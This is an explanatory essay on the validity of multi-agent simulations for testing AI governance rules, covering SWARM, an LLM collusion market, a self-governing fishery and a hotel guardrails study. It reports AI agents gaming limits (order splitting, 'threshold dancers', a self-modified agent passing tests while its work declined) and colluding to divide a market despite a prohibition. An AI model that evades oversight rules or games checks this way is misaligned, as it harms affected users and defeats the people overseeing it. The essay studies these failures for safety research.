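# Can multi-agent simulations validly test governance mechanisms for AI agents?

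## What these simulations are and what is inferred from them

A multi-agent governance simulation is a computer experiment in which researchers put several software agents into an artificial market, commons or town, change a rule the agents operate under, and measure how the group fares. Economists and epidemiologists have simulated human populations in a similar way for decades. The newer studies simulate populations of AI agents to find out which rules would keep them safe and productive once companies and private users deploy them in large numbers. Inferring this from the measurements requires several assumptions, some of which are easy to miss.

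### Agents, rules and sandboxes

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and acts on it, usually in pursuit of a goal. Most of the agents discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out using the agent's tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Two or more agents make up a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows, which can happen without messages if, for example, they edit the same file.

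A governance rule comes from outside the agents. It changes the consequences of their actions or which actions they can take, but not the agents themselves. It may be a tax on each transaction, a random audit with a fine, a suspension for agents with a bad record, a vote, or a filter that blocks certain messages. A sandbox is a closed simulated environment where agents can trade, cheat and go bankrupt without any real person losing money.

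A typical study starts with a choice of population. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, for instance, use mixes such as three honest agents, one opportunistic agent and one deceptive agent. The researchers then run the simulation in at least two conditions, with the rule and without it. Because chance plays a part in who meets whom and what they do, they repeat each condition several times, each time with a different seed (the number that fixes the random draws). At the end of every run they compute an outcome, often a welfare metric that adds up the agents' gains and losses. With $n$ seeds, and $W_s$ for the welfare in the run with seed $s$, the headline result is an average difference:

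$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(W_s^{\text{rule}} - W_s^{\text{no rule}}\right)$$

If $\hat{\Delta}$ is comfortably above zero, the researchers report that the rule helped.

The agents in such a study are either scripted agents or LLM agents. A scripted agent follows hand-written code or fixed probabilities, such as "accept any offer above this price" or "cheat three times in ten". Its label, such as "honest" or "adversarial", is its agent type, which is meant to represent a whole class of real agents. An LLM agent's choices come from a language model, which the researchers give a role and goals in a prompt. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market for controlled experiments, uses LLM agents.

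Anyone can read in a scripted agent's code why it acted as it did, but the agent can't do anything its programmer left out. An LLM agent can act in ways its designers did not expect, and might even find a way around a rule, but its motives are only described in a prompt. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) audit their own simulated hotel market and point out that calling a model a "self-interested seller" does not establish that it maximises profit.

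### Why researchers use them

Real populations of interacting agents are still new. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for their 2026 guide and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that delegate subtasks to temporary agents. In customer service, one agent might pass a query to another, often with only one of them active at a time. There are also few public records of failures, partly because companies worry about their reputation. A regulator who wants to know how a transaction tax would affect a market of ten thousand purchasing agents therefore has hardly any such markets to study.

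Experiments on a live market can also do damage. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a crash among AI agents similar to the "flash crash" of 2010 could spill over into the human economy. Researchers commonly blame that sudden market collapse on automated trading programs far simpler than today's AI agents. A simulation avoids the danger of a real crash. Unlike even a harmless field trial, it also lets researchers replay the same week with and without the rule, or add a saboteur to the population to see what happens.

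Some failures appear only in groups of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In their example of an imaginary retailer, one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of goods at random. Testing either agent alone would probably not reveal this problem, because it arises from how the agents adapt to each other over many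 rounds. For that reason, Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for such systems.

The most ambitious case for testing rules early comes from two papers by Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that the world is drifting towards a vast, unplanned economy of AI agents that is openly connected to the human one. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to step in, so safeguards must be in place beforehand. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds a further reason for urgency. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first arrive as a "patchwork" of limited agents that pool their skills. Safety would then depend a good deal on the rules of the network, as well as each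 model's character.

Tomašev and colleagues propose many such rules, among them automatic trading halts, reputation systems, and deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. They also propose a fee for adding data to a shared database, which rises with the redundancy of the new data. If one agent fills the database with near-duplicates, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever causes an externality, or harm to third parties, pay for it. They concede that redundancy is sometimes useful, so a fee that suits one database could do harm in another. Testing seems necessary because theory alone is unlikely to determine the right fee. They want people to prototype and evaluate different market designs, beginning with narrow and controllable uses.

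Another argument for these simulations is that a researcher studying AI shoppers can, in principle, use the same model that will do the shopping, whereas an economist simulating households has to write an imitation of a household. Where possible, using the same model reduces a large source of error. This doesn't apply to studies with scripted agents, and it helps less when the real market contains models, prompts and tools that the researcher has never seen.

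These arguments show that evidence about rules is worth having before agents spread, but not that a closed simulation can supply it. The advocates are more guarded on that point than a quick reading suggests. Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" to mean linked digital markets in which real agents transact, possibly with real consequences outside. They recommend supervised pilots on, for example, a university campus's energy grid or a farming district's water supply. Insulating a sandbox from the outside world makes it safe but also gives reason to doubt its results, because complete insulation limits economic realism, as they note in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

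### Three kinds of validity

Social scientists use the word "validity" for the question of whether a study supports what people conclude from it. Three kinds matter most here.

- **Internal validity** is whether the rule, and nothing else, caused the measured difference. If the agents in the taxed condition also get more time to negotiate, the study lacks it, because the extra time might explain the gain.
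- **Construct validity** is whether the agents, incentives and measures are what their names say they are. Reid and colleagues give the example of a test that scores "coordination" by counting messages that express agreement, which agents can send while coordinating badly.
- **External validity** is whether the result holds outside the simulation. An agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma (a two-player game in which each does better by betraying the other) may not be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources.

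Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers, funders and a regulator, and checks the simulation against a list of six common threats to LLM simulations. One threat is that agents work out from their prompts what the experiment is about and play along. The providers' prompts have no section on the regulator's interventions, so providers encounter an intervention only through its effects. This guards against that threat but makes the simulation less realistic, because real companies read a regulation, and often lobby over it, well before it takes effect.

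### The argument from sandbox to deployment

Suppose a study finds a positive $\hat{\Delta}$ for some rule, and somebody concludes that the rule would help a real population of agents. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Only the rule differed between the conditions.
2. The simulated agents respond to the rule as the real ones would.
3. The metric measures what we care about.
4. The difference is larger than random noise, and larger than the differences that arbitrary modelling choices would produce.
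5. The sandbox resembles the deployment in the respects that matter.

The first is basic internal validity. Although researchers control the whole program, putting a rule into software often means also rewriting a prompt, a message format or a decision procedure, and any of these changes can itself affect the outcome.

The imaginary retailer shows why the second premise matters. Its $10,000 approval limit is a governance rule, and the stock agent evades it by splitting orders. If that agent were replaced with a scripted one whose code has no way to split an order, the same limit would appear to work, but only because the programmer left out the means of evading it. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge a limitation of this kind in their own work, where the mostly scripted agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as accounting penalties and cannot adapt their strategies in response. An LLM agent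 might discover order splitting, but the researcher would still need some reason to think that it would do so about as often as the agents in the real market.

The third premise concerns the final outcome measure, which can leave out some of the parties a rule affects. If a rule lowers prices, a study that reports only buyers' gains will make it look successful, although sellers may have lost exactly as much. Harm to outsiders is even easier to omit, because somebody has to think of it and give it a value before the program can count it.

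The fourth premise concerns both chance, which is the more familiar problem, and the modeller's choices. LLM agents in particular can behave differently when a run restarts from the same state, so Reid and colleagues insist on repeated runs. Modellers must also decide how much harm a bad transaction does, how many agents are dishonest and how the prompts are worded, often without data. More runs do not help with these choices. Reid and colleagues advise rewording prompts without changing their intent to see whether the group behaves differently. If it does, a result from a single wording depends partly on that wording.

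The fifth premise requires a simulation to resemble the world only in the features that affect how the rule works, since a model that left nothing out would be as hard to study as the world. A short run may be good enough to test a message filter but useless for a reputation system, whose effects build up over months. Reid and colleagues list other simplifications that can mislead, such as a narrow set of available actions and tidier inputs than agents would meet in practice.

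Zhu and Chang propose an overlapping set of checks. Before anyone draws a policy lesson from a simulated agent market, they want evidence that the agents respond to their incentives, that the conditions differ only in the rule, that the effect exceeds the noise, and that the accounts include everybody's gains and losses. Their check on incentives is weaker than the second premise, because a simulated seller could respond to profit in the expected direction but not in the way a real seller would. They also treat a causal claim as invalid if there is a known fault in the incentives or the comparison, but as inconclusive if there are too few runs. An inconclusive result doesn't show that the rule has no effect.

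The argument needs all five premises, so it is less secure than any one of them. If a reader is 80 per cent confident in each and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because real premises are not independent. It also differs from the chance that the rule works, since a rule can succeed in deployment even if the simulation used to support it was badly flawed and gave no good reason to expect success. More modest conclusions need less support. The claim that a tax lowered a particular welfare number, in this model and with these agents, needs only the first premise and enough runs to rule out chance.

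## Three recent experiments and their results

Three studies from 2026 draw conclusions about rules from very different simulations. Aiersilan and Savitt test taxes, audits and freezes on scripted traders. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests penalties for collusion on simulated companies run by language models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) puts five LLM agents in charge of a fishery and lets them write its laws, so it tests the power to legislate rather than any particular law.

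### Taxes, audits and freezes for scripted traders

Aiersilan and Savitt built SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), a framework that simulates agents doing business with one another over 20 periods of 15 steps each. At each step, one agent proposes an interaction and another accepts or rejects it. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but SWARM treats this as hidden because the operator of a real platform could rarely observe it. The operator could see traces such as complaints and repairs, so SWARM uses similar traces to estimate the probability $p$ that an interaction was beneficial.

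Four signals go into the estimate, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The progress signal measures how far the interaction advanced the task. The rework signal starts at 1 and falls each time somebody has to redo the work. The checks signal falls when a verifier rejects the work or flags a misuse of tools, and the engagement signal records whether the other party became more or less involved. SWARM adds them up with fixed weights:

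$$\hat{v} = 0.4\,(\text{progress}) + 0.2\,(\text{rework}) + 0.2\,(\text{checks}) + 0.2\,(\text{engagement})$$

Progress gets double weight because it is the only signal that measures the outcome directly. An S-shaped function then turns the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat{v}}}$$

Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on progress, its work needs no repairs, the checks find no fault and engagement stays the same. Then $\hat{v} = 0.32 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.72$, which gives $p \approx 0.81$. One repair would have lowered the rework signal from 1 to −0.4 and $p$ to about 0.71.

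What SWARM calls "toxicity" is the average of $1-p$ over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of accepted interactions:

$$T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} (1-p_i)$$

Toxicity here means the estimated share of accepted interactions that do harm, not abusive language. Three accepted interactions with $p$ of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have a toxicity of 0.3. The project's website, SWARM's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, describes anything above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems. Because $\hat{v}$ can't exceed 1, $p$ can't exceed 0.88, so even a faultless market would score 0.12.

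Aiersilan and Savitt prefer probabilities to a "safe" or "unsafe" label because a label discards information. If an evaluator is 60 per cent confident that an interaction is beneficial and labels it safe, the label omits the remaining 40 per cent risk, which adds up to a great deal of harm over thousands of interactions. In a companion experiment, they followed a simulated agent that rewrote itself to save money. Over 579 interactions, it cut its costs by 98 per cent and its work got worse. It still passed every pass-or-fail test, but the probability-based measures detected the decline.

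The agents in the main experiments are scripts that generate the signals. Honest agents draw their progress scores from a bell curve centred on 0.8. Opportunistic agents average 0.4, with much more variation and more rework. Deceptive agents make almost no real progress but push up engagement and hide the need for rework. Adversarial agents make negative progress on purpose. Cautious agents deal only with partners whose record is clean, and "threshold dancers" keep their scores just on the permitted side of any limit that would get them frozen.

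Besides taxes and random audits, SWARM has a "circuit breaker" that freezes an agent for several periods when its recent toxicity crosses a threshold. Reputation decay reduces every agent's reputation at the end of each period, so that agents can't rely indefinitely on past good conduct. Another rule charges agents for some or all of the harm their interactions are expected to cause. Welfare is in effect the sum of the agents' payoffs after all these deductions.

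Aiersilan and Savitt combine populations and rules into seven scenarios and run each with five seeds. Their main result compares a baseline that has no rules with "strict governance", which has a 10 per cent tax, audits a quarter of all interactions, freezes agents whose toxicity exceeds 0.35 and cuts reputations by 15 per cent each period. The strict scenario also has two more agents and different payoffs. Average toxicity was 0.300 in both scenarios, but average welfare was 40.2 per cent lower under strict governance, at 108.50 compared with 181.38 in the baseline. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the rules reduced welfare without noticeably improving safety in this configuration.

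Two further scenarios suggest how rules of this kind might fail. With three threshold dancers in a population of eight, welfare reached 354.80, the highest of any scenario, but toxicity rose to 0.353, and none of the five runs met Aiersilan and Savitt's success criteria. They take this as evidence that agents can exploit a fixed limit. In a "red team" scenario, where half of the eight agents were adversarial, toxicity was only 0.308. This figure makes the rules look more effective than they were, because the agents stopped interacting after an early phase of exploitation, leaving no toxicity to measure in later periods.

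Aiersilan and Savitt also varied one setting at a time, again with five seeds for each value. The table lists the results in order from the most lenient value to the strictest.

| Rule | Settings | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on interactions | none → 30% | 136.15 → 72.40 | 0.294 → 0.313 |
| Share of interactions audited | none → 50% | 111.89 → 106.74 | 0.299 → 0.300 |
| Reputation lost each period | none → 30% | 117.72 → 108.16 | 0.292 → 0.303 |
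| Toxicity that triggers a freeze | 0.80 → 0.35 → 0.20 | 146.99 → 108.50 → 38.21 | 0.327 → 0.300 → 0.335 |
| Share of expected harm charged to agents | none → all | 262.14 → −67.51 | 0.315 → 0.315 |

Freezing was the only rule in the table that lowered toxicity, and only at a middling threshold. Audits had almost no effect. Charging agents for harm turned welfare negative and left toxicity unchanged. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this to their scripts' inability to adapt.

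In another companion simulation, they combined the full charge with an acceptance threshold that adapts to experience. Toxicity fell by 34 per cent and welfare was 137 per cent higher than with a fixed threshold. They therefore recommend continuous charges together with something in the market that responds to them, and advise against rigid thresholds.

Aiersilan and Savitt also tried the framework on LLM agents. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, proposed eight times as many interactions as the scripted agents but earned almost the same average payoff (0.544 versus 0.551). GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, turned down about 73 of 80 opportunities to trade in a market with deceptive partners. They conclude from these and similar trials that their rules and measures apply to LLM agents without modification.

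### Fines for companies that divide a market

The agents in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulation can respond to a fine because a language model reads about it before each decision. The simulation uses Cournot competition, a standard economic model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In this model, companies simultaneously choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. The market sets the price, which falls as total output rises.

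The particular market comes from Lin and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 to study whether language models collude. It has two companies and two products, A and B. If $Q_j$ is the total output of product $j$, its price is

$$P_j = \alpha - \frac{Q_j}{\beta} = 100 - \frac{Q_j}{2}$$

with $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 2$. Each company can make at most 100 units per round. In the version that matters here, the first company makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and for the second company the costs are reversed.

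These numbers are enough to work out what competition and collusion would look like. Take product A, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two companies' output. Each company's most profitable choice depends on the other's:

$$q_1 = 60 - \tfrac{1}{2}q_2, \qquad q_2 = 50 - \tfrac{1}{2}q_1$$

Both equations hold when the first company makes about 47 units of product A and the second makes about 27. At these quantities, called the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, neither company can earn more by changing only its own output. The price is $63.33. Product B has the same price, with the two companies' quantities swapped. Each company earns about $1,444 a round from the two products together.

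Now suppose each company gives up the product that it makes at the higher cost. It then has the other product to itself, and its best output is 60 units at a price of $70. Each company earns $1,800, while buyers get fewer units and pay more for each. This is market division, a form of collusion that can arise without a secret meeting if each company notices that its profits rise when it leaves one product to the other. When Lin and colleagues had two older OpenAI models make the decisions, the companies with unequal costs divided the market in all ten reported runs, although nobody had suggested it to them.

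Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted to know what would stop this. Their prompt tells each model to maximise its company's long-run profit and shows it the prices, quantities, profits and market shares of up to 30 past rounds. The model also keeps notes for itself from one round to the next, but it can't send messages to its competitor. They compare three conditions:

- **No rule.** The prompt has no mention of regulation.
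- **Written prohibition.** The prompt includes a notice that forbids coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. It warns that the companies may be monitored, but no penalty ever follows.
- **Enforcement.** A program inspects the market's public figures for signs of collusion and applies an escalating series of penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this the institutional regime.

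The detection program is ordinary code with fixed thresholds, not another language model. It checks for companies that change output in the same direction at once, for differences between them that stay suspiciously small, for a product that one company dominates, and for a company that specialises in one product. A suspect company first receives a warning. If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35 per cent of its profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program bars the company from producing anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Companies can also regain good standing by competing normally for a few rounds. Every round, the prompt includes each company's status and advice to diversify across products, so the model receives the rule as text as well as through the company's profits.

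The penalties are based on the economics of deterrence. A company that cares only about profit will stop colluding if the chance of detection times the expected penalty is at least the extra profit from collusion. In the market described above, the extra profit is about $356 a round and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so even that fine should be enough if the program catches a colluding company at least 57 per cent of the time. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues think this approach is more dependable than instructing a model to behave because it doesn't require the companies to share the regulator's values.

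They set the fine rates using preliminary tests as well as theory. Before the main experiment, they screened a small set of penalty schemes, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best ones on a second family of models. They then chose the final scheme and collected new runs for all the results they report.

They score each run by comparing the companies' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The score is a "collusion tier" from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The complete division described above would count as tier 4. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings. Each pairing was run 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The average tiers were as follows.

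| Pairing | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, two copies | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, two copies | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two copies | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **All runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |

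Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without a rule, 44.4 per cent with the written prohibition and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The prohibition lowered it in four pairings and raised it in two. The clearest increase was between two copies of GPT-5 Mini, which divided the market more thoroughly with the prohibition than without a rule.

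The threat of penalties was not enough on its own. The program had to act at least once in 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Nearly a quarter of these runs still ended in tier 3 or 4. The companies' total profit was about 16 per cent lower than without a rule, partly because they colluded less and partly because they paid the fines.

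Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a written prohibition does not restrain agents that have an incentive to break it, but that public rules with automatic consequences can change what agents do. They suggest that safety researchers could work less on each model's preferences and more on the institutions around it. They also expect the same sequence of warning, fine and suspension to be reusable for other problems, such as auction manipulation or overuse of a shared resource, once someone has written suitable detectors.

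### A fishery whose users write the laws

Rehm examines a shared resource of this kind, but has no outside regulator. His simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends an earlier one in which LLM agents had to keep a fishery from collapsing. Five agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 rounds. If $S_t$ is the stock of fish at the start of round $t$, $H_t$ the group's total catch (at most $S_t$) and $C_{t+1}$ the number of fish the lake can hold in the next round, then

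$$S_{t+1} = \min\{\,2(S_t - H_t),\; C_{t+1}\,\}$$

The fish left after the harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake holds 100 and the agents take 50, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. The largest catch a full lake can sustain is therefore half its capacity.

Every agent needs seven units a round to survive, or 35 for the whole group. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when those run out it starves and leaves the game for good. If the fish run out, the game ends early. Rehm creates three levels of scarcity by changing the lake's capacity. The capacity always starts at 100, and in the two harsher versions it shrinks over the first few rounds.

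| Level | Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

In the duress condition, the surplus from the early rounds exactly makes up for the later shortage, so the group can survive if it wastes nothing. In the fatal scarcity condition, the sustainable catches add up to about 380 units over the 12 rounds, but five agents need 420. Once the lake has shrunk, it can feed only four agents, so the group must find food elsewhere, expel somebody or let somebody starve.

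In the condition without self-government, the agents fish and talk but can't make binding rules. In the other condition, each agent may propose one law per round, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move resources between the agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The software first tests each law on a copy of the fishery. If the law breaks the rules of the game, for example by creating resources out of nothing, the agent that proposed it gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The agents then vote after seeing a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it.

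Rehm ran both conditions on eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, with five seeds per model, for 40 runs per condition at each level of scarcity. A run counts as a success if the community completes all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Agents that the others expel do not count as starved, so a community can succeed by this measure even after shrinking to one member.

| Level | Success without self-government | Success with self-government |
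|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, self-government raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30, but the gain is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, accounts for four of the nine additional successes. It overfished and failed in all five runs without laws, but failed in only one with them. Success rates rose for five of the eight models. Of the other three, one always succeeded, one always failed, and Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes without laws to one with them. Under fatal scarcity, the power to legislate saved one community out of 40.

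Rehm attributes much of that failure to the vote. In the main experiment, 16.9 per cent of the 2,171 valid proposals were laws to expel an agent named on the ballot. The agents passed only 1.6 per cent of these, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposals to limit catches. When Rehm had the agents vote again on the same law in slightly different forms, approval depended heavily on whether the ballot named the victim. He concludes that the way a choice is presented to agents affects which laws they pass more than their ethical beliefs do.

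Three variations on fatal scarcity support part of this account. In one, a single agent could enact laws without a vote, so expulsions always passed, yet only 15 per cent of communities succeeded. Allowing the models to reason at length before proposing and voting raised success to 27.5 per cent, and all eleven successful groups had expelled members. Success was also 27.5 per cent when the community started with 100 units of food in its treasury, but ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five agents by sharing out the reserve. The treasury held more than twice the shortfall of about 40 units, but most groups either failed to pass laws that distributed it in time or ruined the lake anyway.

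### Limitations the authors acknowledge

All three studies list their own weaknesses. Aiersilan and Savitt admit that nobody has calibrated their probability $p$. Calibrating it would require collecting human judgements of many interactions and checking that about 80 per cent of those with $p = 0.8$ turn out to be beneficial. Until someone does this, we don't know whether the toxicity score tracks harm. They did try other weights for the four signals and found that honest agents always scored far above adversarial ones. However, they report an average $p$ of 0.098 for adversarial agents under the standard settings, which looks wrong because the formula can't produce a value below 0.119.

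Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues worry about a different measurement problem. Their detection program relies on fixed thresholds, and companies could learn to stay just below them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. The researchers propose to look for such loopholes deliberately, as security testers do when they attack a computer system.

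The simulated worlds are narrow, as their designers acknowledge. The Cournot market has only two companies, with no contracts, no new competitors and no important private information. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want the experiment repeated with three or more companies and with companies that can talk to each other. Rehm studied one resource and groups of five, and he expects that larger societies, secret ballots or a different majority requirement could change his results. In SWARM, the procedure that determines which interactions go ahead is much simpler than the way real platforms select content or trading partners.

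Aiersilan and Savitt also concede that every agent belongs to one of a few types fixed in advance, whereas a real market would contain types that nobody has described. Because of the cost, their trials with language models were too small to support general claims about such models. Rehm used eight models, but he notes that other prompts, or another way of giving the agents a memory, could still have led to different behaviour.

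Rehm cautions that one-agent rule may have done poorly because the ruler enacted too few laws rather than because power was concentrated. The single ruler enacted 3.27 laws per run on average, compared with 3.73 under majority voting and 10.62 when the models reasoned at length. He suggests testing a ruler that reasons at length to separate the two explanations.

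## Was the rule the only thing that changed?

An experiment isolates the effect of a rule when its conditions are identical except for that rule. Adding a rule to a simulation usually changes other things as well, even when researchers rerun the same program with the same seed and switch on only that rule.

Let $W(r,s)$ be average welfare when the rule is off ($r=0$) or on ($r=1$), and let $s$ stand for everything else about the simulation. If the researchers also change $s_0$ to $s_1$ when they switch the rule on, the difference they report has two parts:

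$$W(1,s_1)-W(0,s_0)=\underbrace{\big[W(1,s_1)-W(0,s_1)\big]}_{\text{the rule}}+\underbrace{\big[W(0,s_1)-W(0,s_0)\big]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

The two conditions show only the combined effect of the rule and the other changes. Separating them requires a third condition, $W(0,s_1)$, which has all the other changes but not the rule. Running more seeds won't help, because both effects recur in every run.

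### A hotel market with two offer forms

Zhu and Chang discovered this problem in their own work. They had built a market in which one language model plays a hotel and another plays a guest. Each guest has private values for extras such as breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout, and an outside option, meaning the benefit of booking elsewhere. The hotel asks two rounds of questions and then makes an offer. If a package $S$ is worth $V(S)$ to the guest and costs the hotel $C(S)$, and the guest pays $p$ and gives up an outside option worth $o$, then

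$$\underbrace{V(S)-p-o}_{\text{guest's gain}}+\underbrace{p-C(S)}_{\text{hotel's profit}}=\underbrace{V(S)-C(S)-o}_{\text{welfare}}$$

A discount alone moves money from the hotel to the guest without adding to welfare, because the price cancels out. A rule can raise welfare only by leading to more worthwhile bookings or better packages.

The experiment tested two rules, called guardrails. The information rule blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives. The conduct rule stops the hotel from making inessential extras compulsory. The first version of the experiment compared a market with both rules to a market with neither, and welfare was higher with the rules at all three model sizes.

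But the two markets also used different forms. Without the rules, the hotel filled in one package and one price, which the guest could only accept or refuse. With the rules, the hotel's form had a basic package and a list of optional extras, and a program picked the best combination for the guest. Suppose a guest values a room at $150 and breakfast at $10. If the hotel offers the two together for $170, the guest refuses and welfare is zero. If it offers the room for $140 with breakfast as a $30 extra, the guest books only the room. A hotel in the market without rules might have made the second offer if its form had allowed optional extras.

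Zhu and Chang then gave every hotel the form with optional extras and every guest the same choice procedure. The program applied the rules only after reading the hotel's offer. They used the same 30 guests and the same three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the change in average welfare from adding both rules.

| Model size (parameters) | Different forms | Same form | 95% interval for the same form |
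|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The gain shrank by 92 per cent with the smallest model and became a loss with the middle one. Someone could defend the original comparison by arguing that the form is part of the conduct rule, because the rule requires a form with optional extras. That would be a reasonable definition of the intervention, but a platform might then get most of the benefit by redesigning its form without prohibiting anything.

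Most of the gain with the largest model remained, but its pattern is odd. The rules slightly lowered welfare when used separately, by 3.5 and 8.4 units, but raised it by 23.8 when used together. About three quarters of that increase came from completed bookings rising from 77 to 90 per cent, which is only four more guests out of 30.

### Repeated runs, seller prompts and scripted hotels

Because each guest had gone through each condition only once, Zhu and Chang suspected that the gains were due to chance. They took the four guests with the largest gains under the 14-billion-parameter model, an average of +229, and ran each of them three more times per condition. The average gain fell to +37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. One guest who had gained 191 units now lost 68.

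Some fall was to be expected, because these four guests were picked for their extreme results. But the original figures already show how much the average gain depended on them. Their gains add up to 916 units, while an average gain of 23.8 over all 30 guests comes to only 714, so the other 26 must have lost about 8 units each on average.

In the repeated runs, randomness in the model's output accounted for half of the variation, and the rules for about 5 per cent. Zhu and Chang also swapped the "rules" and "no rules" labels for the four guests in all 16 possible ways. Half of these arrangements gave an average difference at least as large as the actual labels did. With so few guests and so much noise, only an effect of about 181 units would probably have been detected.

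The third experiment tested whether the simulated hotel pursued profit at all. It used the same model with three prompts and ran each prompt twice with each of three guests. The hotel earned an average profit of 25.8 under a prompt that stressed compliance and 57.5 under the standard "self-interested" prompt. Under a prompt that pushed harder for profit, it earned only 33.8, although it asked about five times as many questions aimed at finding out what the guest would pay. Eighteen conversations are too few to rank the prompts, but they show that nobody had yet established that the hotel's behaviour followed its stated goal.

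The fourth experiment shows why the hotel's goal matters. Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with two scripts and ran each on 60 guests. One script searches all possible offers for the most profitable one. The other forces guests to take up to two extras that cost the hotel more than they are worth to the guest.

| Scripted hotel | Change in guests' gain | Change in hotel's profit | Change in welfare |
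|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The two rules helped guests equally in both cases, but they lowered welfare in one and raised it in the other. A hotel that knows exactly what each guest would pay can charge that amount, so it earns the most from the package whose value exceeds its cost by the widest margin. That package is also the best for welfare, so the rules can only push the hotel toward a worse one. If a hotel instead pushes wasteful extras, the rules can raise welfare. Their effect on welfare therefore depends on which kind of seller the language model is, and the third experiment did not settle that.

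### Why the verdict is not "guardrails fail"

Zhu and Chang apply their four checks to their own experiments.

| Check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sellers respond to their incentives | Inconclusive |
| Conditions differ only in the rules | Invalid for the first version, passed by the second |
| The effect exceeds the noise | Inconclusive |
| The accounts include everybody's gains and losses | Passed |

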